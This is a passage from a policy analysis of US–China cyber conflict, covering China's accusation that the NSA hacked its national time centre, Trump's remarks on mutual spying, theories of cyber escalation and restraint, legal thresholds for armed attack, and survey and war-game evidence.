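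China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a technical account the same day, which the state-run outlet Huanqiu carried in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* ("Ironclad evidence"). CNCERT describes the intrusion in stages:

1. From March 2022 the hackers used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on more than ten employees, taking their contacts, texts, photos and locations.
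2. In September 2022 they got the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. Between April and August 2023 they used these to log in more than 80 times and look around.
3. From August 2023 they planted an early version of a tool on the administrator's computer. It was crude enough that they had to switch off the antivirus software before each use.
4. In March and April 2024 they installed better, customised tools. In May and June they moved on to the centre's firewall and the server that checks who is logging in, and stole data from that server.

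The ministry spoke of 42 "special cyberattack weapons". According to CNCERT, that number includes add-on modules and malicious files as well as complete tools. The three main tools kept a foothold in the network, hid the hackers' traffic and stole data.

CNCERT blamed the NSA mainly because the data-stealing tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform. But the Shadow Brokers leaked DanderSpritz in 2017, so other hackers have had years to study and copy it. CNCERT also says programmers built the newer modules between 2016 and 2018. A module from 2016 would predate the leak and point more strongly to the NSA, although hackers can fake those dates. CGTN adds that most of the attacks came between midnight and dawn in Beijing, which is the afternoon in Washington, but a careful hacker from anywhere might choose those hours, expecting the office to be empty.

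CNCERT links the phone hacking to Operation Triangulation, a campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky found on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. Kaspersky's discovery shows that someone could hack phones this way, but the company didn't say who.

It's quite plausible that the NSA did this. A timing centre that serves the Chinese military is an obvious target for an American spy agency, and the method fits a well-resourced state. The sabotage claim is much weaker. CNCERT describes tools for getting in, hiding and copying data, and says the hackers aimed to steal secrets over a long period. It also says they tried to attack the timing system, but it doesn't describe any tool for breaking it or show that they reached it.

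American agencies also had to infer a plan for sabotage from access alone in the case of Volt Typhoon. They had somewhat better grounds, because those hackers mostly stole passwords and then waited, whereas the hackers in Xi'an were stealing data as a spy would. On the published evidence, the Xi'an case was espionage, though control of the login server could also become useful in a war.

The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* compares the centre to the US Naval Observatory, which keeps time for the American military. It notes that hacking a service with military uses would not necessarily break the voluntary norms that governments agreed at the United Nations. It adds that neither China's allies nor private security firms had supported China's accusation. By contrast, agencies from thirteen countries had signed the August 2025 advisory on Chinese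 hacking.

Washington didn't engage with the details. An NSA official told The Record that the agency "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations. The US Embassy did not address the charge in its reply to the Associated Press. It called Chinese hacking the most active and persistent threat to American government and business, according to Fortune's *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). GDN Online reports that the embassy also brought up the hacking of telecom companies. Beijing tends to respond the same way when Washington accuses it.

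### What Beijing does about it

China usually responds by protesting. In 2022 Beijing denounced the US Embassy over the university case. Feng reports that in August 2026 the foreign ministry complained that Washington had never answered the Time Service Center charge, and that the ministry also asked for talks on an equal footing. The same article quotes an unnamed expert as saying that a US-based group called NightEagle had been stealing from Chinese AI, chip and defence organisations since 2023. If that's true, the theft would break Washington's own rule against commercial espionage only if the group passed something to American companies, which the expert didn't claim.

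Wanted notices are a newer response. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over alleged cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, held there that February. *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Master and Lee) reports that China also said it had raised its concerns with the United States. During the debate over the OPM breach ten years earlier, an American official had worried that indicting Chinese hackers would lead China to indict NSA employees. The wanted list is close to what the official feared, but its practical effect is probably small, since NSA hackers are unlikely to travel to China.

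China's limits on buying American technology can cost American companies a lot of money, but they're hard to tie to a particular intrusion. Reuters reported in 2015 that the number of Cisco products on China's main list of products approved for central government purchase had fallen from 60 in 2012 to none by late 2014. Snowden's leaks are an obvious explanation, and a network without American routers is presumably harder for the NSA to enter. But China was also trying to help its own manufacturers. In May 2023 China's internet regulator, citing security risks, told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. Many observers saw that as a response to American limits on chip exports.

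The motive is also unclear in a more recent case. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* says that Chinese purchasing restrictions had reportedly kept Nvidia's H200 AI chips out of the country, even though Washington had licensed some sales. Trump said this was because China wanted to develop its own chips.

None of these measures clearly goes beyond what Washington has done in response to Chinese intrusions. China has not announced takedowns like the FBI's, although CNCERT did publish the addresses of servers it said the NSA had used. China also hasn't announced a retaliatory hack or threatened force over any of these cases.

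### "What they do, we do too"

In May 2026 Trump met Xi in Beijing. On the flight home he told a reporter that he had brought up Chinese cyberattacks, that Xi had talked about American attacks in China, and that "what they do, we do too", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Asked whether he meant spying or infrastructure, he said spying.

The reporter then asked about code that China was putting in American infrastructure. Trump replied, "Well, you don't know that," then called it very possible and added, "we're doing things to them." He had begun by comparing the two countries' spies, but this answer came fairly close to saying that both sides pre-position code in each other's infrastructure, though he never said that American hackers were inside Chinese power or water systems.

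This is only Trump's account, and CSIS notes that neither government's official summary of the conversation mentioned cybersecurity. Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) suggests that Xi may have partly acknowledged Chinese hacking. That inference seems weak, because Xi could have complained about American operations without admitting to any Chinese ones.

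When a Fox News interviewer brought up Chinese hacking of American telecom systems in mid-2025, Trump answered, "You don't think we do that to them? We do," according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, promptly reported this as an admission in *Trump admits U.S. hacks China* (2025). In April 2026, Trump gave a similar reply about a breach that an interviewer said the FBI had called major, according to Raw Story's *Trump shrugs off cyber attack from foreign adversary*.

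Trump gave Fox News an interview on 18 November 2026 from Shenzhen, where he was attending an Asia-Pacific summit. He said he probably wouldn't ask China to stop spying, because China would then ask him to stop and he wasn't sure he would (Raw Story, *Trump reveals one promise he’d refuse during key trip* (2026)). He also said, "I think we spy better than they do" (*'We Spy Better Than China'* (2026)).

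James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, had said much the same in 2015, but only about the theft of the OPM files. Trump was speaking as president about the whole relationship, including, more vaguely, infrastructure.

This candour may make each side's reactions more predictable, because if both leaders accept that the other's country spies on theirs, neither has to treat the next discovery as a betrayal. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, who have studied public cyber accusations with a Chinese partner institution, have called for "candor about divergent views", though they weren't writing about Trump.

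The other interpretation is that Trump gave China permission to spy. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump tells China it's OK to spy* (2026) takes this view in its headline, and Stein (2026), in *Trump On China's Spying on the US*, thought the president had appeared to shrug off an alarming surge in Chinese operations. CSIS called the remarks a notable concession that may have added uncertainty. Deterrence depends on the other government expecting a penalty, and China has little reason to expect much of one from a president who won't ask it to stop.

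Trump's remarks about espionage can reasonably be read as candour. He was describing what both countries already did, and his remarks did not stop his Justice Department from seizing Chinese hacking tools in August and October 2026. The case for reading his remarks as permission is stronger for infrastructure. American agencies had said with high confidence that Chinese hackers were preparing to disrupt essential services, but Trump told reporters that they didn't know that. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington was less worried about those intrusions than its advisories suggested.

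### What outsiders can't see

Within weeks of the OPM theft becoming public, American officials were telling reporters which options they had considered and why they disliked each one. No comparable account has come from Chinese officials. Outsiders don't know whether Chinese leaders debated a harsher response to the Time Service Center intrusion or who, if anyone, argued for one.

Even the timing of the disclosure is hard to interpret. The MSS says it detected the intrusion from the beginning, according to Huanqiu's *先后启用42款特种武器 “北京时间”遭美国网攻更多细节曝光* ("More details of the US cyberattack on Beijing Time"). This may be a boast, but if it's true, the ministry watched hackers steal data for more than two years, then waited over a year to tell the public. It disclosed the intrusion less than two months after the thirteen-country advisory and eleven days before Trump and Xi agreed to their trade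 truce. The ministry may have wanted to answer the advisory or gain something in the trade talks, or it may have just finished its investigation.

Covert replies are even harder to identify. China hacks American agencies so often that a break-in meant as retaliation would look like any other. Because the NSA stays silent, outsiders often can't confirm the American operation that might have provoked it. Some of the Chinese intrusions in the American record could be such replies. The one partial explanation that has leaked, from the Geneva meeting in 2024, linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan, not to American hacking. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne told a Lawfare podcast that when China would use such access is "a really hard question".

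## Why has neither side answered an intrusion with force, and has restraint invited more?

The officials who described Washington's debates to reporters never mentioned anyone proposing a military strike on China over a hack, and Beijing's debates haven't leaked. So the main question is why force apparently never came up, rather than why leaders rejected it. There are six main explanations. Some of them are about why leaders avoided smaller steps, such as naming a culprit or sanctioning a ministry, and may not explain why they didn't use force.

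### Both governments spy

Each government does much of what it accuses the other of doing, which makes it awkward to call the other's spying an act of war. The best evidence is that American spy chiefs said they would have carried out the OPM theft themselves. Trump also said he admitted to Xi in May 2026 that America hacks China too, according to Adam Segal's *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

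The political scientist Josh Rovner calls hacking between states an intelligence contest, which has different rules from a military one. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, find his argument compelling for peacetime. Countries that catch each other's spies generally expel or jail them and carry on spying.

Volt Typhoon fits this explanation less well. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) wrote that attacks threatening to disable civilian infrastructure were "well outside the bounds of traditional espionage". Yet Washington responded to Volt Typhoon about as mildly as to spying. Perhaps governments tolerate whatever they also do themselves, and American military hackers plant code in foreign systems too. If so, the tolerance would end when one government did something the other didn't believe it did itself, such as cutting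 off a city's water in peacetime.

### Both governments are exposed

A government with badly defended networks has good reason not to start an exchange of cyberattacks. American officials worried about Chinese retaliation in 2015. American networks are still exposed, which Ferren and colleagues blame on insecure products, old equipment and unsteady government policy.

China is less exposed than the United States, though. Ferren explains in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* that American hackers have fewer ways into Chinese networks because China's firewall filters traffic crossing the border, its laws require network operators to have security controls, and it buys more of its technology at home. So exposure explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint.

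Fear restrains a government only while waiting looks safer than acting. If war seemed close, a government that expected to lose its power grid might attack first.

### Proof is slow, and publishing it gives away secrets

In 2015 officials told reporters that publicly blaming China for the OPM theft could reveal how American spies knew it was responsible. Healey and Jervis add that secrecy confuses governments too. Very few people know both which operations their country is running and which it is suffering, so even a senior official may not know whether a Chinese intrusion was a response to an American one.

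This explains well why a government would stay silent after an intrusion, but not why it would avoid force. Washington had enough proof to accuse China publicly over both Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and its responses were still mild.

Slow attribution would no longer restrain leaders if they decided to act without waiting for it. They might do so after a blackout during a standoff over Taiwan, when the likely culprit would seem obvious.

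### Other interests weigh more

American officials have repeatedly cited diplomacy with China to reporters as a reason for restraint. Diplomatic talks made the Obama administration reluctant to blame China for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) theft, and a trade truce reportedly led the Trump administration to shelve sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

But from April to October 2025 the two countries were in a trade war and had much less goodwill to protect. Washington knew about both Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon by then, and it still isn't known to have considered force over either. Trade seems to influence whether Washington imposes sanctions. If the truce collapsed, or if American manufacturers found other sources of rare earths, Washington would probably impose harsher sanctions rather than launch air strikes.

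### Nothing visibly broke

A president who wanted to answer the OPM theft or Volt Typhoon with force would have had no physical damage to show the public. The victims of the theft got credit monitoring, and no one is known to have lost power because of Volt Typhoon. Ferren writes that American policymakers and the public "broadly tolerate ongoing cyber competition", whatever they say about it.

How visible the harm is may matter as much as how severe it is. The OPM theft and Salt Typhoon may have badly damaged American intelligence work, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies felt it.

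The lack of visible harm and mutual spying are the explanations that best fit the record. They cover all the main cases and help explain why force never came up. The lack of visible harm would stop producing restraint once an attack hurt many people, although surveys suggest that Americans would tolerate more damage from a hack than from a bomb.

### The response came in secret

Healey and Jervis acknowledge that responses to the worst cyberattacks may look mild only because some were covert. They note that in 2018 Trump reportedly let the CIA run many more cyber operations with less oversight. The targets in those reports were Iran and Russia, but Ferren and colleagues write that American offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns. Some secret retaliation against China is therefore very likely, even if nobody can match it to a particular intrusion.

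Secret retaliatory hacking makes the record less peaceful than it looks, but it doesn't contradict the claim that neither side has used force. It lets angry officials respond without a public confrontation.

Covert retaliation works as long as the secret is kept and the other government recognises the hack as retaliation. If voters learned about a major attack, they might demand a response they could see. And if Beijing didn't realise that an American hack was retaliation, it might treat it as a fresh provocation and hit back.

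Fear of a war between nuclear powers also limits what both governments will risk. Healey and Jervis write, in a version of their article published by the Atlantic Council, that countries understand there are "tacit upper limits" above which the victim would go to war. The cases can't show how strong this fear is, because neither government is known to have come close enough to using force for the fear to matter.

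### Why hacking may keep rivals calm

Scholars have asked more broadly whether cyber operations tend to lead to war. Erica Lonergan, who has also published as Erica Borghard, told the Atlantic Council that most practitioners and academics used to assume they did. The consensus has only recently started to change, mainly because of research using war games, statistics and surveys.

Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen studied hacking between rival states, the countries most likely to overreact to each other. They found that rivals tend to respond only to lower-level incidents, and that the responses are usually tit-for-tat and meant to stop the intrusion, not to overpower the other side. In a later Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen used data on operations from 2000 to 2016 to argue that cyberattacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. Because this work relies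 on known incidents, it misses secret retaliation, and the real exchanges may have been harsher.

Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, find the cause in the tools themselves. They give four reasons why a government that wanted to escalate would find hacking frustrating:

- An operation may not be ready when a crisis starts, because hackers need time to get into the right system.
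- Its effects are uncertain and often limited.
- Using it has a cost, since the victim can find and fix the flaw that made it possible.
- The victim has few military responses that would suit a cyberattack.

The last reason is the most relevant to the use of force. If China wiped the computers of an American bank, it isn't clear what the Pentagon could bomb that would seem proportionate. But these reasons only make escalation difficult, and a government that had spent years getting into a rival's power grid would already have overcome the first difficulty.

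Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think rivals avoid escalation because they learn each other's limits. In their account, states compete constantly in cyberspace and have tacitly agreed on how far they can go without starting a war. Because the hacking never stops, the two scholars see little use in threatening to punish it. They recommend constantly disrupting the other side's hackers, and they think this would gradually teach each government what the other will accept. US Cyber Command adopted a similar strategy, called persistent engagement, in 2018.

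A Lawfare article on their theory explains that governments can help this process along by saying their aims are limited and by avoiding alarming moves elsewhere, such as a huge military exercise near a rival's border in the same week as a cyber operation. Chatham House cites the scholar Jacquelyn Schneider, who points out that the strategy assumes governments get used to constant hacking and so become less likely to overreact.

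It's hard to say whether this bargaining has worked for pre-positioning. American officials have called Chinese access to civilian infrastructure unacceptable, but Chinese hackers have kept trying to gain it. The two governments may have failed to agree, or they may have tacitly accepted that each can plant code but not use it. Their behavior would look the same in either case until someone used the code.

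### When the calm could end

Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains how hacking can grow even if neither government wants a fight. To protect itself, a government breaks into a rival's networks to see what the rival's hackers are planning. The rival finds the intruder but can't tell whether it is there to watch or to prepare an attack, so the rival hides its own hacking better and breaks into more networks. The first government then has more reason to worry than before.

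The theory helps explain the record since 2015, because under it hacking can become steadily more aggressive without anyone using force. It also suggests that Beijing could see a purely defensive American operation as a threat. Buchanan later co-wrote *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, which treats a US–China crisis as the situation in which hacking would be most likely to push governments towards force. In calmer times, political considerations may cancel out any such pressure.

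Healey and Jervis try to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists. They accept that hacking has not yet led to war between states, but think this depends on conditions that may not last. They describe four ways that cyber operations can affect a conflict.

| Their name for it | Circumstances | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure Release | Relative peace | Leaders who feel they must act choose a hack over something deadlier |
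| Spark | Hacking becomes more intense | A reckless or mistaken attack causes a crisis |
| Pull Out the Big Guns | A severe crisis over something else | Governments use dangerous attacks they had been holding back |
| Escalation Inversion | War looks likely | Each side is tempted to strike first |

Their example of pressure release is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone. Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers, and Iran did not respond violently.

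The inversion is the most worrying of the four for a conflict over Taiwan. Access to a rival's network can disappear as soon as someone fixes a flaw or changes a password, so a government that expects war has a reason to use its access while it still works. Healey compares this to a Cold War plan to base American nuclear bombers close to the Soviet Union. The bombers were a serious threat but easy to destroy on the ground, so they would have given Moscow a reason to attack early in a crisis. A country with powerful hackers and weak defences gives its rival a similar reason to attack early.

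Healey and Jervis also argue that hacking has been intensifying for decades. The US military's central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. This growth is suggestive, but it may partly reflect the spread of computers. Healey and Jervis reject that objection because governments also took bigger risks with old techniques, as when Russia stole emails and then released them to influence an election.

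They call their pessimistic conclusion preliminary. Since 2020, a great deal of hacking has drawn no armed response, which supports the optimists. But the United States and China haven't come to the brink of war in that time, so the more dangerous parts of the theory remain untested.

### Did restraint invite more hacking?

Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in their September 2026 report that American efforts to deter China's cyberattacks "have not changed its behavior". They think this has left China able to threaten systems the United States needs, while Washington can't credibly threaten enough in return to make it stop. A Council on Foreign Relations (2022) task force had already listed "A Failure to Impose Costs" among its findings. CNAS (2025) warned that Beijing would keep escalating its operations to "spy, steal, and sabotage with near impunity".

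These critics think the penalties have been too small, but none of them is asking for military force.

The trend from the OPM theft to Volt Typhoon supports the argument that restraint has invited more intrusions. Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon write in Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) that, over the course of this trend, China went from using hacking mostly for espionage to being capable of "strategic-level cyber effects".

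But the same trend could have appeared even if China had ignored the American response. McAuliffe and Mulvenon trace the Chinese military's interest in this kind of warfare to the late 1990s, well before Washington's restrained response to the OPM theft. In 2017 Xi told the armed forces to speed up their use of AI and automation. Much of the growth in Chinese hacking probably comes from a long-term plan to be able to fight the United States, and a few more indictments wouldn't have changed that plan.

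The summer of 2015 provides better evidence for the critics. Commercial hacking fell sharply as Washington threatened sanctions that could hurt large Chinese companies. The Cipher Brief observed at the time that none of the explanations for the drop suggested that China now considered private companies off limits. It also reported that many observers expected the change to be temporary, which proved correct.

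So a serious threat seems to have changed China's behaviour for a while, on a matter where China could give something up without much harm to itself. Washington has never publicly made a comparable threat over ordinary espionage or pre-positioning. Small penalties didn't stop the hacking, but there is much less evidence about whether large ones would have.

### Would punishment work?

The September report recommends more offensive operations against Chinese campaigns and the equipment that supports them, and many more takedowns. It also recommends that Washington develop credible threats of sanctions, export controls and joint action with allies.

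Ferren himself made one of the strongest replies. In the article he wrote alone, before the Trump administration published its cyber strategy in March 2026, he called deterring hacking with more hacking "an illusion". He argued that China has so many contractors and hacking groups that it can rebuild faster than American hackers can disrupt it. He also wrote that China hacks for reasons it considers non-negotiable, including preparation for war, and that sanctions on front companies "impose no meaningful cost". Disrupting Chinese groups in peacetime also reduces American readiness, because hackers who spend their time on it aren't preparing for a war.

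The two positions are closer than they sound. Ferren wrote that changing Chinese behaviour would take penalties outside cyberspace, such as restrictions on trade, and the report recommends developing some of these. Segal describes the report's offensive operations as a way of "buying time" while the United States fixes its own networks, which is a more modest goal than making China stop.

The record of the milder tools supports Ferren's doubts, since Volt Typhoon kept operating after its botnet was taken down. Stronger economic penalties might do more, but Segal concedes that some of the report's recommendations "carry real risks of retaliation from Beijing". China showed in 2025 that it can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

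Even extreme punishment may not stop a determined enemy from hacking. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) describes a wave of attacks by Iran-backed hackers on American infrastructure. At least twelve states reported attacks on water utilities in July 2026, months after the United States had gone to war with Iran. The comparison with China is imperfect, because Iran has already been bombed and so has less to lose than China, which sells a great deal to the United States.

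Scholars also disagree about whether constant offensive operations make cyberspace calmer, as Fischerkeller and Harknett expect. After eight years of the strategy, Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, accept that disrupting hackers may make their work harder but doubt that it will bring long-term stability. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026), in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*, reply that critics should engage more carefully with the theory. They also note that it now influences many countries' cyber strategies, but its popularity with governments doesn't show that it works.

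Heavy economic penalties could plausibly reduce commercial theft again, at least for a few years. They seem much less likely to persuade China to give up its access to American infrastructure, because that access would be most valuable in a war, when the United States would impose sanctions anyway. Better defences are more likely to work against pre-positioning, because they limit what China could do with its access and don't require Beijing's agreement.

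### What Washington says it will do

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America*, published on 6 March 2026, is far more combative than Washington's past responses to intrusions. It promises to use offensive operations, to "raise the costs" for aggressors and to sanction "lawless foreign hacking companies". It also states, "We will not confine our responses to the “cyber” realm." That wording covers military force, but it could equally mean sanctions or indictments, which Washington has already used.

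The document is only seven pages long and, as James Lewis points out in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), names no adversary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier government policy. Lonergan also sees continuity with the more aggressive approach that began in 2018 and continued under Biden. She describes a growing consensus in Washington that the United States should worry less about escalation.

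That consensus draws some support from research like hers, which makes it a little risky. Scholars found that hacking rarely escalated in years when governments were mostly careful. If officials conclude from this that they can stop being careful, the finding may no longer apply. Healey and Jervis warned in 2020 that leaders who believe the system will stay stable whatever they do may end up destabilising it.

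The strategy also calls American hackers and their tools "the best in the world". Meanwhile, Ferren writes that the administration has cut CISA's budget and staff. Lawfare's Tom Uren asked whether aggressive hacking could make up for "lukewarm defensive efforts". This combination of confidence in offense and cuts to defense resembles the one Healey compared to the bombers.

Beijing probably doesn't take the threats at face value, since Washington shelved sanctions on the MSS. Segal adds that Trump undermines any deterrent message when he equates American and Chinese hacking.

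The most concrete change since March is a programme that lets approved companies hack certain international criminal groups under federal authorisation and direction. Trump created it in a memorandum signed on 12 August 2026 (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*). The programme excludes hackers directed by foreign states as targets, so it doesn't authorise companies to go after Volt Typhoon (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*).

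Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, reads the memo as a signal to adversaries that the United States is hardening its position. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. Such mistakes would be especially easy in China, where some hackers steal for profit and also work for the Ministry of State Security. An American company could break into what it believed was a criminal gang's server and find that it had attacked one of the ministry's contractors.

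## What happens when a cyberattack does physical or economic damage?

No publicly known hack between the United States and China has wrecked machinery or cut off a city's power. The evidence on how countries respond to such damage therefore comes from attacks on other countries and from studies that asked ordinary citizens and military officers how they would respond. Most of it points towards restraint, though very little of it concerns an attack that killed people.

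### When the law would allow force

The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force between states but lets a country defend itself against an "armed attack". The Charter was written in 1945, before cyberattacks existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) notes that governments still have no agreed criteria for when a hack counts as an armed attack.

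Most governments that have taken a position judge a cyberattack by its effects. If it causes the sort of harm a bomb would, they treat it as they would a bombing. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave as examples triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam and flooding the area below, and interfering with air traffic control so that planes crash. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has suggested more detailed tests, including how severe the harm is, how soon it appears, and how directly it follows from the attack.

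CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, records the American position in *National position of the United States of America (2021)*. Under that position, a cyber operation would likely count as an armed attack if it caused or was about to cause "death, injury, or significant destruction". The United States could then respond with ordinary military force if the response was necessary and proportionate. Washington also holds that a government may judge for itself who was responsible, without absolute certainty or publishing its evidence. So in the American view, slow attribution is more of a practical obstacle to striking back than a legal one.

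The United States also argues that any illegal use of force gives the victim a right to defend itself, which CCDCOE's *Self-defence* calls an outlier position. The International Court of Justice set a higher threshold in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, holding that only "the most grave" uses of force are armed attacks. Under the American position, a president could in theory claim a right to use force in response to fairly minor sabotage.

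The phrase "about to" could also matter for Volt Typhoon. The group's access to American utilities isn't an armed attack, because the hackers haven't destroyed anything. But if a war over Taiwan looked close, American lawyers could argue that the same access had become an imminent threat.

Purely economic harm is harder to classify. The American statement mentions people and property, so it isn't clear what would follow if hackers ruined a large bank without causing physical damage. France said in 2019 that "considerable physical or economic damage" could be enough to make a cyberattack an armed attack. Finland said only that whether this would apply to the collapse of a country's financial system needed further thought. France also noted that no state had yet called a cyberattack on itself an armed attack, and as far as is publicly known, none has since.

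Beijing has said much less about when it would use force. In CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, the Chinese government urges states to handle the law of war "with prudence" and not to turn cyberspace into "a new battlefield". EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, says China treats the application of self-defence law as unclear until there is an international consensus. The law professor Julian Ku sees a sharp divide between the two countries' positions and, in *How China’s Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum*, questions whether Washington's long effort to persuade China to apply international law to cyberwarfare has been effective. China is probably reluctant partly because an agreed threshold would also establish when the United States could lawfully use military force against it.

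China is stricter than the United States about ordinary hacking. It says breaking into another country's networks without permission can violate that country's sovereignty, while the United States says remote operations against computers abroad aren't automatically illegal. Taken literally, China's position makes much of both countries' spying unlawful, but it leaves unclear whether any hack would justify a military response.

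Chinese commentators sometimes use the Western test. After the MSS accused the NSA of hacking China's national time centre, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review (2025) discussed when a cyber operation amounts to the use of force. It cited the Tallinn Manuals, legal guides written mostly by experts from the United States and its allies. Their test is whether the operation's scale and consequences are comparable to those of a conventional attack. A magazine article isn't government policy, but it suggests that Beijing could adopt this threshold if it ever wanted to justify a harsher response.

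### What surveys find

A government with a legal right to use force may not want to use it. Scholars disagree about whether people respond to the damage an attack does or to the kind of weapon that did it. This is called the "effects-based vs. means-based debate" in slides from the Hoover Institution (2020). If only the damage matters, a hack that kills fifty people should provoke as much anger as a missile that kills fifty.

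In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider randomly assigned Americans to read about a cyberattack, a conventional attack or a nuclear attack, each described as having the same effects. People who read about the cyberattack were less willing to support retaliation with force, even when they thought the attacks were about equally serious. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, after the cleared strips that stop a forest fire from spreading.

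Public support for retaliation still depends heavily on the damage. In an earlier experiment, Kreps and Debak Das (2017) varied the features of a hypothetical cyberattack on the United States. Support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher when the attack killed or injured Americans than when it only cost them money. People were also somewhat more supportive of a wide range of responses when both political parties agreed on who was to blame.

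Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022) found much the same when they showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television-style news reports of terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Some of the attacks were carried out by hacking and others by conventional means. Among the hacks, only the deadly ones produced strong support for military retaliation. Anger, rather than fear or a sense of threat, linked the attacks to that support.

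Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023) thought that people might be more forgiving of hacks because hacks are usually secret. To test this, they varied the weapon, the damage, how certain the victim was about the culprit, and how long it took to find out. Certainty and timing affected support for retaliation most. The scale of the attack made little difference because support was high throughout.

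That last result is hard to reconcile with the other studies, though differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap. But if Hedgecock and Sukin are right about secrecy, part of the firebreak comes from doubt about who carried out the attack, and the firebreak would shrink if investigators could identify the attacker quickly and confidently. People may also support "retaliation" in general while opposing air strikes in particular, and it is easy to miss that difference when comparing surveys.

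### What players do in war games

Schneider has also studied six strategic war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had already done serious damage. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack. When the other side hacked them, they tended not to respond with force.

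Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano studied simulated crises between rival states in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). They compared groups that could use cyber operations with groups that couldn't. Cyber operations tended to give players a way to respond without military force, much as a cyber operation did for Trump in his 2019 standoff with Iran.

A larger set of games is less reassuring. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analyses a crisis game with 580 players, in which each group led a country against a nuclear-armed rival. Some groups learned that their own nuclear control systems might be vulnerable to hacking, and others learned that they had a way to hack the rival's. Overconfidence was a bigger danger than fear of being hacked. Groups that believed they could disable the enemy's nuclear forces were more inclined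 to attack them, while fear of being hacked didn't push players to use nuclear weapons first.

None of the survey respondents or war game players had to live with the consequences of their choices. A survey respondent has a few minutes to think about a fictional attack, usually knows who did it, and will never see the retaliation. War game players at least have to argue with each other and deal with an opponent, and those at the Naval War College were much closer to the people who would advise a president.

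Public opinion is probably better evidence of the pressure on leaders than of what they would do. The experiments suggest that an American president would face strong demands for retaliation after a deadly hack. But the president would also know about the risk of nuclear war and about American operations that the public has never heard of, and both might be reasons to resist those demands. The evidence on China is even thinner, because most participants were American and nobody has published a comparable study of the officials who would advise Xi.

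### What governments have actually done

Real attacks have mostly drawn responses that stop short of force.

| Attack | Damage | Strongest publicly known response |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran (discovered 2010) | Roughly 1,000 nuclear centrifuges | None openly declared |
| Sony Pictures, United States (2014) | Thousands of computers, plus stolen emails and films | Sanctions on North Korea |
| Ukrainian electricity grid (2015) | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Public attribution to Russia |
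| NotPetya, worldwide (2017) | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Sanctions and indictments |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States (2021) | Fuel shortages after a shutdown of several days | A presidential warning to Russia and new security rules |
| Albanian government (2022) | Disrupted public services and wiped data | Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran |

Stuxnet was malware that made Iranian centrifuges spin until they broke. Reporters attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially taken responsibility. It's the clearest case of physical destruction by hacking, and it would very likely meet the American threshold for a use of force. Iran had few good military options against either country. In the next few years, hackers linked to Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi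 oil company Aramco. Many analysts saw these attacks as retaliation, though Iran never said they were.

The Sony case shows how much freedom leaders have in describing an attack. Although the North Korean hackers had threatened cinemas that planned to show Sony's film, Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" and said it wasn't an act of war. He could have called it a foreign attack on American soil.

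Ukraine's blackout came during a conflict that had already killed thousands of people. Russian forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so six hours without electricity added fairly little to the harm Russia was already doing. Ukraine was also much weaker than Russia, so a military response to the hack would have been reckless.

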